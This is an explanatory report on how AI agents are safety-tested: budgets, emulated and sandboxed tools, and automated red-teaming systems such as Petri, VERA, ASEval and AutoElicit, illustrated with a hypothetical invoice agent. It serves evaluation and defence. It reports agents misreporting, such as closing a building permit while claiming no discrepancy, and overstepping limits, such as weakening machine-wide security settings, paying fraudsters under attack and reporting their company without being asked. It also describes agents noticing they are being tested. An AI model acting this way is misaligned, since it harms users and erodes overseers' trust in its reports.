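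A good tester won't choose combinations at random. An experienced bookkeeper knows that holidays and changes of bank cause problems together, and might test that pair on the first day. But this experience helps only with combinations that a bookkeeper would recognize as dangerous. Language models can drop an instruction when they summarize, and someone who has only worked with human clerks has no reason to expect that.

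### A budget for the invoice agent

Suppose the company tests its invoice agent by hand. It buys copies of the mailbox, the contact list and the bank for $20,000 each. It pays $500 for each of 200 situations, runs each one once, and pays someone $100 an hour to spend half an hour on each transcript.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 3 × $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Situations | 200 × $500 | $100,000 |
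| Reading | 200 × ½ hour × $100 | $10,000 |
| Total | | $170,000 |

Computing would add about $400. The total depends most on the price of each situation. At $200 each, the total falls to $110,000, and at $2,000 each, it rises to $470,000. If the company needs one $300,000 tool, the total rises by $280,000.

Suppose one designed situation in 200 exposes a severe failure. The company would find one on average, but by the formula for independent runs, it has a 37% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would need 598 situations, which would cost about $390,000.

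The rate of one in 200 is an assumption, and hand-built tests often find failures at a much higher rate. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding program Claude Code, did verified harm in 20.9% of the risky tasks that Feng and colleagues scored for it. At that rate, 200 situations would expose about 42 failures. But those tasks placed known kinds of traps where the agent would encounter them, and the resulting harms varied in severity. The company should expect a much lower yield because its budget is for finding severe failures that remain after its developers have dealt with the kinds they already know.

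One run per situation may also be too few. If the agent pays the thief only one time in ten even in the right situation, a single run will probably miss it. Ten runs of each situation would raise the chance of catching it to 65%, if the company has built that situation. But reading all 2,000 transcripts would cost $100,000, as much as designing and setting up the situations. The company could save most of that by using code to check the payments and reading only the transcripts that look suspicious, but it would then miss bad conduct that happened to end well.

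Hua and Lian's spending on a real project was split similarly. Their experts spent about 110 hours working on eight tasks and checking results, which cost roughly $13,000 at $120 an hour. The 192 runs and their automated grading cost about $5,000. The $18,000 total excludes pilot tests and error correction. Their budget allowed them to build only one company.

### What handwork is good for

A team might still do much of this by hand, because people who know a job can say exactly what doing it properly involves. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of tests for agents that do office work, finds that tasks designed by experts have the most precise requirements. For the invoice agent, an expert would know how much checking a careful bookkeeper does before paying a new account, and so when a payment to a thief is the agent's fault.

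Automated judges also need something to be checked against. For this purpose, In and colleagues present their experts' labels as a gold standard, but the three experts often disagreed about which steps caused a failure. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed only 16.2%, and 56.1% were blamed by only one. This disagreement matters less to a team that only needs to know whether a run failed, since three people can agree that a payment went to a thief while blaming different steps. But a team that wants to know what to fix shouldn't rely on one expert's labels.

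Careful grading can eventually save as much time as it takes. The 1,000 hours spent on *Mind2Web 2* included writing scripts that now grade new agents without a person, and human checkers found the scripts' verdicts correct 99% of the time. Where an outcome is clear enough for code to check, a team can write an expert's judgment into a script once and apply it to every later run.

The invoice company can reuse what it bought in the same way. Testing the next version of the agent on the same 200 situations would cost only $10,400 for computing and reading. If the developers have fixed the failures found the first time, the repeat test will mainly show whether those failures have come back. For another $110,000, the company could instead build, run and read 200 new situations with the tools it already owns. If the yield stays at one severe failure per 200 situations, the chance of having found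 none falls from 37% after the first round to 13% after both.

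## Replacing real tools with simulated ones

The invoice company spent $60,000 of its $170,000 testing budget on copies of a mailbox, a contact list and a bank. It might not need them. An agent sees only the text that a tool returns, so anything that writes believable replies can stand in for the tool. But each reply also has to agree with all the earlier ones, which is difficult.

### Four ways to answer a tool call

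Testers can choose among four kinds of environment, which differ in fidelity, or how closely each behaves like the real one. Fidelity generally rises from top to bottom in this table, and so does the cost or the risk.

| Environment | What answers the agent's calls | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | A language model that makes up each reply | Needs only a description of the tool | Replies may contradict each other |
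| Coded mock | A small program that keeps its state in memory | Consistent, fast and easy to reset | Covers only the cases its author thought of |
| Sandbox | Real software on an isolated computer | Real behavior, including odd error messages | Takes hours to set up, and some services can't be installed |
| Live system | The actual service | Nothing to imitate | Mistakes affect real people |

Emulators make it possible to test agents with many tools, including ones that don't exist yet. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained agents in an environment of more than 5,000 simulated tools, which would have taken far too much engineering to build for real. Their system replays a recorded reply to a tool call if it has one, and otherwise a language model writes the reply.

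A coded mock of a bank subtracts $4,200 from the balance once and then shows the same new balance every time the agent checks. A tester can reset it and rerun it thousands of times for almost nothing. But consistency doesn't guarantee fidelity, which the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as related to correctness but distinct from it. A mock bank might follow its own rules perfectly and still lack the real bank's daily transfer limit. A simple mock also changes only when the agent acts, whereas a real mailbox receives mail during a run. *Agent-World* (2026) mentions one framework, ARE, in which events happen on their own schedule.

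Sandboxes avoid much of this guesswork because the software is real, but people still have to prepare the tasks. *SpecOps* reports that preparing the 369 tasks in OSWorld, which run on real operating systems, took more than 1,800 hours of work, or nearly five hours a task. Qi and colleagues recommend keeping two sandboxes, one to test whether the agent attempts unsafe actions and one to test whether someone can get the agent to bypass the rules that restrict its tools.

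Live systems have the highest fidelity, but *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) notes that the easily accessible ones often only let an agent look things up. Tests on these read-only systems can't expose failures such as a misdirected payment.

Of the 40 test suites that Li and colleagues reviewed, 34 let the agent call real or imitation tools in an isolated setting. Of the other six, four run real tools in containers (sealed-off parts of a computer), one uses live websites, and one uses an emulator. Reported unsafe behavior is more common in the more realistic suites than in less realistic ones aimed at similar risks. The suites also differ in tasks and scoring, so realism may not fully explain the difference.

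### One emulated step

Suppose the invoice agent has found the printing firm's invoice for $4,200, looked up the account number, and called the transfer tool. The emulator receives three pieces of text:

- the written description of the transfer tool;
- the history of the run so far, including an earlier reply that gave the balance as $40,000;
- the call itself, with the firm's account number and the amount.

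It uses these to write a reply that marks the transfer complete and includes a confirmation number and the new balance of $35,800. The agent reads the reply and goes on to the next invoice.

The emulator wrote "$35,800" because that figure fits the text it received. It keeps no ledger, and no program subtracted 4,200 from 40,000. If the agent asks for the balance again after two more payments and a refund, the emulator has to work it out from scratch, using a longer history. *EnvScaler* (2026) gives this lack of a lasting state as one reason to build environments from code instead.

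An emulator can also fill in details the tester left out. If the agent looks up a supplier who isn't in the contact list, the emulator can invent an entry, which then remains part of the environment. This saves setup work. ToolEmu, the emulator system that Ruan and colleagues built in 2023, also uses invented details to deliberately create difficult situations for the agent.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) explains that each ToolEmu test case comes with notes on what the user's instruction leaves out and which actions would be risky. An adversarial version of the emulator uses these notes to generate a state of the environment in which the agent is likely to go wrong. In one example, a user asks an agent to grant delivery access to Alice Smith, and the agent could let in the wrong person because its information is ambiguous.

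For the invoice agent, the notes might describe a request that names only "Hartley" and the risk of paying the wrong firm. When the agent searches the contact list, the emulator makes up entries for Hartley Print and Hartley Printing, with different account numbers, so nobody has to write them. The agent's best move may then be to ask the bookkeeper which firm to pay, so the test is unfair unless the tester makes sure there is somebody for it to ask. The emulator generates only part of the situation here, but other programs generate whole situations.

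### What ToolEmu found

ToolEmu used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools in 36 groups, including a bank, a payment app, hospital records, smart locks and traffic control. Its 144 test cases were all harmless requests that left out something important. Li and colleagues put the testing time at about 15 minutes with the emulator, compared with about 8 hours with a real sandbox.

Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. Every case was designed to invite a failure, so this rate is a poor guide to how often the agent would fail in ordinary use. People also reviewed failures flagged by the system and accepted 68.8% of the failures they reviewed as real-world risks.

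Li and colleagues mistakenly call the other 31.2% a "false positive rate". A false positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless runs that a judge wrongly flags, whereas the 31.2% is the share of flags that reviewers rejected. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers reject 31 of the flags. If the judge missed no failures, 931 runs were harmless, and the false-alarm rate is 31 in 931, or 3.3%. If there were only 200 runs, the same 31 rejected flags would give a false-alarm rate of 24%.

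A flag may be rejected because the emulator wrote a reply that no real tool would give, or because the judge misread a run in which the agent did nothing wrong. Better emulators would help only with the first problem.

Other researchers could reuse ToolEmu without building its 36 sets of tools. Bonagiri and colleagues ran its 144 cases on 12 newer models, each with three sets of instructions, for a total of 5,184 runs. A team that had to build the tools first would probably never have run this experiment. With the standard instructions, the models' average safety scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.78 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling the agents to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm raised the scores by 0.40 on average. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, but it quit 72% of the tasks.

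### Testing the emulators

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately language models can act as the emulator. They ran a small model as the agent in coded environments from *EnvScaler*, such as a mutual fund's records or a phone login system. A program recorded every tool call and the full state before and after it. The team picked 400 single steps from these recordings, covering 167 environments.

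For each step, seven leading models received the complete state, the agent's call and the tool's code. They had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the state. A program then compared both with what the code had done and accepted only exact matches.

This is easier than an emulator's usual job. ToolEmu's emulator, for example, had no code to read and had to infer the state from the history. The benchmark is meant to separate mistakes in a single step from mistakes that build up over a run. It isn't a realistic use of an emulator, since anyone who has the code could run it instead.

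The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven models when they answered without reasoning first.

| Changes the call should make | Steps | State exactly right | Reply exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% | 66–84% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22–50% | 10–96% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% | 12.5–81.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% | 8–74% |

The models were nearly perfect on calls that should change nothing, such as lookups and invalid requests. On the 300 calls that should change something, they got the state exactly right only 10% to 23% of the time.

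Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the number of changes grows. Some calls with many changes are easy, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, because the model only has to repeat one pattern. Calls that change several unrelated things are harder. In a larger set with 100 steps for each number of changes, the models were right 53% to 81% of the time when there was one change, and 1% to 6% when there were five.

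Letting the models reason before answering made little difference for most of them. With reasoning, they got 19% to 25% of the state-changing calls exactly right. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19%, but every other model's score changed by less than three percentage points. Models newer than these seven may do better.

The worst mistakes for a tester are those that don't show in the tool's reply. For four of the seven models, on calls that should have made three changes, 72% to 86% of the cases with a wrong state still had a reply that matched the real one exactly. Neither an agent reading such a reply nor a person reading the transcript would have reason to suspect an error, at least until a later reply contradicted it.

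### Is exact matching too strict?

Some of these errors wouldn't matter in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of the replies to failed calls, mainly because it gave the error message without the brackets and labels around it. An agent would usually understand the message either way.

State scoring is also strict. In one step, a tool should have recorded when a user entered a login code. Qwen3.5 listed all five changes, but its time was 34 seconds off, so the whole answer counted as wrong. No model could have predicted the exact time, because the code reads the clock only when it runs.

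Liu and colleagues report that, across six models, 23% to 28% of the wrong states on calls with three or more changes involve a time or another value that exists only once the code has run. Even if all of these states counted as correct, the models would still get 58% to 70% of the calls wrong. This allowance is generous, since many of these states also contained other mistakes.

The other mistakes are more serious. When a call should have created a new record and a model got the state wrong, the model left out that record 68% to 79% of the time. For a bank, the missing record could be the line in the payment history showing the agent that it has already paid.

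Looser scoring gives much better results. In *SynthTools* (2025), an automatic checker judged 94% of emulated tools' replies correct by one of the paper's tallies and 86% by the other. Most of the tools made no mistakes in eight to ten trial calls, while about one in ten made two or more. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which concerns models built to act as emulators, uses a grader that takes into account that the emulator can't see the real state. The grader checks the reply's format, any facts that can be verified, and whether the reply fits what happened earlier.

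These scores are consistent with *EnvSimBench*, where the replies were also much better than the states. Good replies may be enough for testing an agent that answers questions, but the state matters more for an agent that moves money, because that is where the harm occurs.

### How an emulator can create or hide a wrong payment

An emulator, like a badly built copy of a bank's website, can cause a false duplicate payment. Suppose the emulator confirms a transfer to the printing firm but later writes a payment history that omits it. When the firm sends a reminder, an agent that checks the history before paying will pay again, even though it did what a careful bookkeeper would do.

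Suppose the bookkeeper has already paid an invoice by hand, and the agent pays it again without checking. A real bank would carry out the transfer, since it has no record of which invoices the company has paid. But the history given to the emulator includes the earlier payment, so the emulator replies that the invoice has already been paid. The run looks harmless because no money moves.

Liu and colleagues found mistakes of this second kind. In one step, an agent tried to mark a task as complete. The state showed the task as still in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was "already completed" and changed nothing. In another, an agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings, and four models refused to record them. Three of the four gave invalid latitudes as the reason, but the tool's code had no rule excluding those latitudes, one of which was 38.75, about the latitude of Washington,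 D.C. The models seem to have relied on how such tools usually behave instead of the code they were given.

If the emulator creates a false failure, someone spends half an hour reading the run and may well notice the mistake. But testers concentrate on runs that look suspicious, so they will probably miss a real failure that the emulator hides.

Failures created by the emulator also become a serious problem when real ones are rare. If the agent truly fails in one run in 1,000, and the emulator creates a false failure in one run in 100, then about ten of every eleven apparent failures are false. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that agents can learn from an imperfect emulator. A judge gave a small model's imitation of tools 3.77 out of 5, which the researchers considered good enough. That may be right for training, where a few bad runs among thousands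 do little damage, but the result of a search for rare failures can rest on a single run, which an emulator error could invalidate.

### Letting code keep the books

One remedy is to store the state in a file that holds the balance, the contacts and the payment history, and to give the emulator the current version at every step. The emulator then doesn't have to reconstruct the balance from a long history, so an early arithmetic mistake is less likely to spread.

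The models in *EnvSimBench* were given the state, however, and still got most changes wrong. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model for the task. It got about 27% of the state-changing calls exactly right, slightly more than the best of the seven leading models, but did no better than those models on calls with five or six changes. Giving an emulator the state is therefore not enough if it also has to update that state.

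It is safer to let code make the changes and use the language model only for text. In the invoice test, a short program can move the money and add each payment to the history, while a language model writes a supplier's answer to the agent's question. This division is safer because only one balance is correct, while almost any sensible answer from the supplier will do. A team that has already used a pure emulator can still check its transcripts by adding up the payments and comparing the total with the balances the emulator reported.

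### Mocks built from recordings

Writing a mock of a real service requires knowing how the service behaves, and its documentation often leaves out limits and error messages. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) used test accounts to record the behavior of real applications, including Slack, Instagram and the office platform Lark. People wrote some valid calls for each tool, and a language model then produced faulty versions with missing fields, wrong data types, out-of-range numbers or contradictory details. The team sent all of these calls to the live service and saved the replies. A language model used the recordings to write a program that imitates the service.

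To check the result, the team took 50 recorded calls to Lark, half successful and half failed. They recreated the state before each call and sent the same call to the mock. A judge decided whether each reply counted as a success or a failure.

| How the team made the mock | Accepted valid calls | Rejected invalid calls | Agreement with Lark |
|---|---|---|---|
| From documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
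| From recorded calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

The mock made from documentation did only slightly better than chance. It rejected more than half of the valid calls, often by enforcing rules that Lark doesn't have. In a payment test, such a mock would hide many failures by refusing transfers that the real bank would make.

The 94% figure comes from only 50 calls, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 84% and 98%. It also measures agreement on success or failure, which is easier to achieve than leaving the state exactly right. Because the team recreated the starting state for each call, the check doesn't show whether the mock stays accurate over a long run.

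With this method, people still had to set up the applications and accounts, write the first valid calls, decide how the data fit together, and check the tasks. Some services are also harder to record. Each valid call to a live bank's transfer tool moves money, so a team would need a test account that the bank has agreed to. Recordings also contain only what happened while they were being made. If the bank never lost a connection after executing a transfer, the mock won't either, and the tester will miss the double payment that can follow.

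### Setting up real software automatically

A team doesn't need simulated tools if a program can prepare the real software. *SpecOps* tests agents on real Gmail accounts and a real Ubuntu file system. One language model writes the test, another reviews it, and a third sets up the situation, for example by sending an email from "David" that asks for the third-quarter projections. Others then start the agent, watch the screen, check the mailbox or files for changes, and report any bugs.

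*SpecOps* ran 99 tests on five agents. On average, a test took under eight minutes and cost about $0.73, or about $72 in total. The system reported 164 bugs that people confirmed and 15 that they rejected, and it missed 26. All 510 setup steps worked. When the researchers deliberately broke the setup 20 times, such as by cutting the internet connection, the system stopped without attributing the failure to the agent.

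This is much cheaper than the $500 for a situation that a person designs and sets up. But the tests covered ordinary features, with one test for each, and many of the bugs were probably minor. In the example with David's email, the agent left "[your name]" in its reply. The results are weak evidence of how well the system would find a severe failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks.

The setup also limits security testing. *SpecOps* adds mail to an account by sending it from one fixed domain, and it can't change the date. It couldn't reproduce a thief writing from a supplier's real address. When something can't be set up as planned, the system adjusts the test, which keeps it running but might remove the detail that made the scenario dangerous. A company could get around the address limit by running its own mail server, but it can't install its own copy of its bank's systems.

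### Do AI-built sandboxes make emulators unnecessary?

Emulators made sense in 2023 because building tools took so much labor. Language models now write much of that code. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to build 1,000 environments for about 57 cents each. The average environment has 35 tools, a database and about 2,000 lines of code. The system starts with a short description, such as "an online shop", then writes the tasks, the database, sample data, the tools and the code that checks the results, in that order. It runs most of these pieces as it goes. When one crashes, it sends the error message back to the model and tries again, up to five times.

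The team argues that such environments are more reliable than emulators and cheaper to use, since an emulator may need to call a language model at every step. This seems right for the invoice agent's bank, because at 57 cents there is little reason to use a language model's estimate of the balance instead.

The objection is weaker for fidelity. These environments don't imitate any particular service, so the code may be consistent and still differ from the bank the company uses. The Lark mock that a model wrote from documentation alone shows how large the difference can be. The builders also accepted errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage to save money, and their checking system can return the verdict "Environment Error".

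AI-built environments may also be too small to reveal rare failures. The system creates only the tools and database tables that its planned tasks require. An agent that tries something unplanned, such as changing a supplier's details in the contact list, may find no tool for it, although the real system would have made the change. Environments contain only 129 sample records on average, far fewer than a working mailbox. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* adds that environments invented freely by language models tend to be too similar to each other and too easy. Its own method converts real tool services into programs, then tests and revises the code until it works.

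Emulators are still useful for writing the parts of an environment that consist of ordinary language and for answering tool calls that nobody foresaw. A team might therefore start with an emulator to explore many tools and odd requests quickly, then rebuild the promising situations with a coded mock or real software. The team would need to check separately whether a failure found this way would also happen in the real system.

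Simulated tools save the invoice company a limited amount of money. Suppose a model writes the mailbox, contact list and bank for a few dollars, and the company pays a programmer $4,000 to check them for a week. That leaves $166,000, enough to design, run and read about 300 situations instead of 200. If one situation in 200 exposes a severe failure, the chance of finding at least one rises from 63% to 78%. Nearly all of the money now goes on situations, at $500 each, because a person still has to think of them and fill them in.

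## Generating and steering test situations automatically

A language model can do much of the work of thinking up test situations and filling in the details. It can invent the supplier, write the emails and produce a thousand variations overnight. But if nobody looks at the results until morning, most of those runs will test situations in which the agent never fails.

In a search, the tester runs the agent in some situations, then proposes new ones similar to those that produced the most worrying results. Suppose the thief's email arrives and the agent fills in a transfer to the new account, then stops and asks the bookkeeper. No money has moved, so a tester who samples at random would record a clean run and go on to an unrelated task. A tester who searches would treat the half-finished transfer as a lead and try the same email with the invoice due today or the bookkeeper away.

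Such leads are scarce when failures are rare. If the agent behaves perfectly in its first 500 runs, the tester has no idea where to look next.

### Learning from weaker agents

One way around this is to study an agent that fails more often. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), before language models could act as agents. One of their agents drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and failed if the car hit a wall. The other kept a jointed humanoid figure standing from a random starting posture and failed if the figure fell. Once fully trained, a typical humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 attempts.

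The team wanted a program that could look at a starting condition and predict whether the agent would fail. Such a predictor has to learn from examples of failure, and collecting even 100 falls from the finished humanoid would take about 11 million attempts. But earlier versions of the same agent, partway through training, had fallen much more often, and the team already had records of those falls. It trained the predictor on them and then searched as follows:

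1. Draw many starting conditions at random from those the agent would normally face.
2. Score each one with the predictor, which costs almost nothing.
3. Run the agent from the one with the highest score.
4. If the agent doesn't fail, draw a new set and repeat.

The table gives the average effort needed to find one failure, for the median of five agents.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
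| Attempts, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, with the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

In the median case, the search needed 198 times fewer attempts for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The time savings were smaller, 27-fold for driving and 61-fold for the humanoid, because the times in the table include training the predictor.

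Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, rerunning the starting postures that had made the humanoid fall during training. This typically took about 10,000 attempts to find a failure, far fewer than random testing needed. For one agent, however, it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those postures but still fell from others. A company that retests its invoice agent only on situations that caused trouble last year could miss other failures in the same way.

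The predictor works only if the finished agent fails in roughly the same ways as the weaker ones. This may not hold for language models. A weak invoice agent might fall for clumsy forgeries, while a stronger one spots them but gets around the bank's transfer limit, which the weak agent could not have done. A predictor trained on the weak agent's failures would then lead the tester to keep trying forgeries instead of testing the transfer limit.

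The method also needs many starting conditions that are easy to generate. A posture is just a list of joint angles, so a computer can sample millions of them. A realistic mailbox with a matching payment history takes much more work to create, so recent systems have a language model write it.

### Petri, step by step

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free program in which one language model, the auditor, sets up a test situation and leads the agent through it. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the program to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, whose guide *Petri Concepts* explains how it works. A test of the invoice agent would go like this:

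1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short paragraph that tells the auditor what to investigate. It might say: "See whether the agent will pay a supplier's new account without checking that the change is genuine."
2. The auditor plans a scenario. It writes the agent's standing instructions, describes the tools the agent can call, and sends the first request as the bookkeeper.
3. The agent answers or calls a tool. If it searches the mailbox, the auditor makes up the emails it finds. No real code runs, so the auditor is also the emulator.
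4. The auditor reads what the agent did and decides what happens next. By default this can go on for 30 turns.
5. At any point, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try something else.
6. A judge, another language model, reads the finished transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception, citing the messages that support each score.

Rolling back lets the auditor search within a single run. Suppose the agent reads the thief's email and asks the bookkeeper to confirm the new account. The auditor can return to the moment after the agent read the email and add a second email, in which the supplier threatens to stop deliveries. The discarded branch stays in the auditor's memory but not in the agent's. Since both branches start from the same history, the tester gets a fairly clean comparison, apart from randomness in the agent's choices, and doesn't have to repeat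 the earlier steps.

Branches make failures harder to count. If the agent has a 10% chance of paying the thief on each branch and the auditor tries five, the run has a 41% chance of containing a payment. A tester who records only whether the run failed would report about four times the agent's actual failure rate.

Rollbacks can also confuse the judge. In Meridian Labs' example, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode who has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada. If the agent urges caution, the auditor might roll back, leave out the savings, and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. On the new branch, the agent has no information about the savings, so a judge that reads both branches must not blame it for ignoring them.

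Since the auditor invents the tools' replies, it can make the same mistakes as any emulator. Because it has been told to look for bad behavior, it may also create situations where bad behavior is hard to avoid. Petri's judge therefore scores the audit as well as the agent, and flags runs in which the auditor failed to carry out a valid scenario.

### A pilot with 111 seeds

For Petri's first release, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. In several runs, an agent with a routine job such as summarizing documents came across wrongdoing at its fictional company and tried to report it without being asked. The researchers then removed features of the scenario one at a time. Agents reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, or when the company's leaders weren't involved. Some agents tried to report things that were explicitly harmless, such as putting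 sugar in candy.

That is a real discovery about how these agents behave, and it came from a few runs and a good follow-up. But the behavior appeared in several models within 111 seeds, so it can't have been very rare in such scenarios. Anthropic called the set "not enough to explore many possible edge-case behaviors" and said that using current AI systems as auditors fundamentally limits the tests. By the rule of three, even if the seeds had been a random sample of real use, 111 clean runs would rule out only failure rates above about 2.7%.

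Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and changes meant to stop agents from noticing they are in a test. It also describes how people write seeds. They collect ideas from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues, draft rough seeds, try them on a few models, and revise them after reading the transcripts. Anthropic suggests including older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in these trials to see whether a seed can provoke any misbehavior, since older models misbehave more readily. Uesato and colleagues used weaker agents for much the same purpose.

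Petri automates the search within a run, while people do most of the searching between runs. This still saves a lot of work. Anthropic says testing an idea takes only minutes of hands-on work, and according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a full set of more than 170 seeds typically takes a few hours to run. But if nobody thinks of a particular situation, such as a bookkeeper's holiday coinciding with a change of bank, no seed will include it, and the auditor would have to come up with it on its own.

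### Combining harms, triggers and environments

A program can propose test situations by combining items from lists, without needing a person to think of each one. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with a system called VERA, described in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*. A language model read about 800 research papers and sorted what it found into 124 kinds of harm, 77 ways of triggering harm and 30 kinds of environment, such as email or payments.

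These lists allow 286,440 combinations, many of which make no sense. For each pair of a harm and a trigger, VERA tried ten environments and kept those in which the harm was possible. Removing duplicates left 39,078 candidate goals, and VERA turned 1,600 of them into working test cases.

Each VERA test case has a specific harm to look for, a fixed starting state, and a short program that checks whether the harm occurred. To create the starting state, a language model writes commands for real software running in a sandbox, including a mail server and a payment system. For a fraud case, the commands might set up a pending transaction. VERA saves the commands and replays them before every run, so all agents face the same situation. A second language model then talks to the agent for up to ten turns, reads its replies and tool calls, and changes its approach if the current one fails.

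Combining conditions helps find failures that need several of them at once. There are 4,845 ways to combine four of 20 unusual conditions, and building all of those situations by hand would cost the invoice company $2.4 million. If a program can build each one for about a dollar, and a run costs $2, building and running them all would cost under $15,000. Having people read and judge the transcripts at $50 each would add another $242,000.

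The lists still limit what the program can find. VERA created a new category only when at least five papers or attack scenarios supported it. This keeps out nonsense, but it also excludes any kind of harm that nobody has described yet or that appears in only a single incident report. VERA can place a known harm in an unfamiliar setting, which is useful because many accidents probably happen that way.

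*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts from human examples instead. It defines 16 kinds of risk, and experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each. A language model expanded each set of seven into 100 more candidates, and the team kept 60 of each 100. With the originals, this gave 1,072 scenarios. The system depends on the 112 scenarios that people wrote, although the paper calls it fully automated. At $500 each, those would cost $56,000, or about $52 for each scenario in the final set. Two reviewers checked 160 of the generated scenarios, and 96% of their ratings were acceptable or better on all three qualities they judged.

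Every scenario lists the tools it needs for looking things up, taking safe actions, and taking actions that overstep the agent's authority. The system simulates these tools and keeps their state in memory. Another language model plays someone who pushes the agent to hurry.

In one run, the agent was processing a building permit. According to a summary, all inspections had passed, but the records showed the fire inspection was still pending. The agent looked up the records, was told to keep things moving, wrote that it had found no discrepancy, and closed the permit. No step required a clever attack, and a busy official could easily put the same pressure on an agent in real life.

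The judge rated 47.1% of runs unsafe across 12 agents, with each run lasting at most four turns. When Jia and colleagues allowed ten turns in 180 of the scenarios, the unsafe share rose from 43% to 49%, and for failures that build up over many steps it rose from 63% to 80%. A search that keeps its runs short to save money will miss some of these failures.

### Two ways to count a failure

An agent can handle a situation well in one run and badly in the next, so researchers have to decide how many runs must fail before the situation counts as a failure. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran every test case three times. Its looser measure is the share of cases with at least one failed run, and its strictest is the share in which all three runs failed.

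ASEval starts with harmless conversations that language models wrote for everyday uses such as managing files. It sets up the files for each conversation, discards any that don't work, and then has another model alter the conversation to introduce a risk. Some changes are standard tricks developed for chatbots. Others exploit things only agents do, such as reading files, remembering earlier sessions and working through long tasks. The team tested 11 models in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The first three rows of this table are averages across those models, and the last row is derived from the first three.

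| | Standard changes | Agent-specific changes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three runs fails | 22.9% | 47.4% |
| At least two fail | 14.6% | 34.1% |
| All three fail | 8.9% | 21.8% |
| Average failure rate per run | 15.5% | 34.4% |

The chance that an agent fails on a single try is 34.4%, the average of the three figures above it, not 47.4%. Averaging the rows counts every failed run once because, for example, a case that fails in two of its three runs appears in the first two rows. By any of these measures, the agent-specific changes at least double the failures.

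The failures are also concentrated in certain cases. GPT-5.4, the safest model in the test, failed in 7.6% of its runs with agent-specific changes. If every case had been equally risky, it would have failed all three runs in about 0.04% of cases. It did so in 2.1%, nearly 50 times as many. A case that has failed once is therefore much more likely to fail on another run than an untested case is, so variations on it are a sensible place to search next.

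A search for one harm can also turn up others. Ma and colleagues also had their judge give each run a general safety score. Among cases that never produced the intended harm in three runs, 14% scored low enough to suggest some other unsafe behavior. A program that checks only for the intended harm would have counted these cases as safe.

### Why failure rates under attack can mislead

VERA's attacks succeeded even more often, in 90.6% of runs when it controlled the user's messages and in 93.9% when it could also alter what the tools returned. These rates are alarming for a company whose agent deals with hostile strangers, but they are weak evidence of how often an agent will cause harm in ordinary use.

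These figures don't include how often such an attack would occur. Suppose the invoice agent complies 94% of the time when the person instructing it, normally the bookkeeper, is determined to commit fraud. If a bookkeeper attempts this in one task in ten million, the failure will happen about once in 10.6 million tasks. The agent that garbles an account number once in 20,000 tasks fails about 500 times as often, without any attack.

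An attack success rate also depends on the attacker. VERA's attacking model has up to ten turns to find an approach that works, and a better attacker or more turns would raise the rate even if the agent stayed the same. Feng, Lin and colleagues try to isolate the value of this steering by comparing the 90.6% with the 70.5% of runs in which agents completed a harmless version of the task. That comparison can't isolate it, because the first figure counts harm done and the second counts tasks completed correctly. To measure what steering adds, they would need to run the same attacks with a fixed script.

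A low failure rate under attack doesn't guarantee that an agent is reliable either. An agent trained to refuse suspicious requests might resist every attack in the set and still make errors such as swapping digits. These rates are most useful for comparing agents on the same cases, or for judging an agent that will face real attackers.

### Searching for accidents

A search for accidental harms can exclude attacks altogether. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a search, called AutoElicit, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It starts from ordinary tasks in OSWorld. For each task, a language model proposes a plausible harm that could occur along the way, then slightly rewords the instruction to make that harm more likely. The reworded instruction must still be realistic and innocent.

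AutoElicit then runs the agent and checks the result. If no harm occurred, it uses what the agent did to reword the instruction again. In one case, the user wanted a new remote-login account with limited rights. The agent changed the security settings for the whole machine, which made every account easier to break into.

The search began with 361 combinations of a task and a possible harm. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, it eventually produced harm from up to 72.5% of the combinations that involved the operating system and up to 60.8% of those that used several applications. These percentages count combinations that led to harm after repeated rewording, so Claude Haiku 4.5 causes harm far less often in ordinary use. The results still matter more to the invoice company than VERA's do, because a real customer might type any of the reworded instructions.

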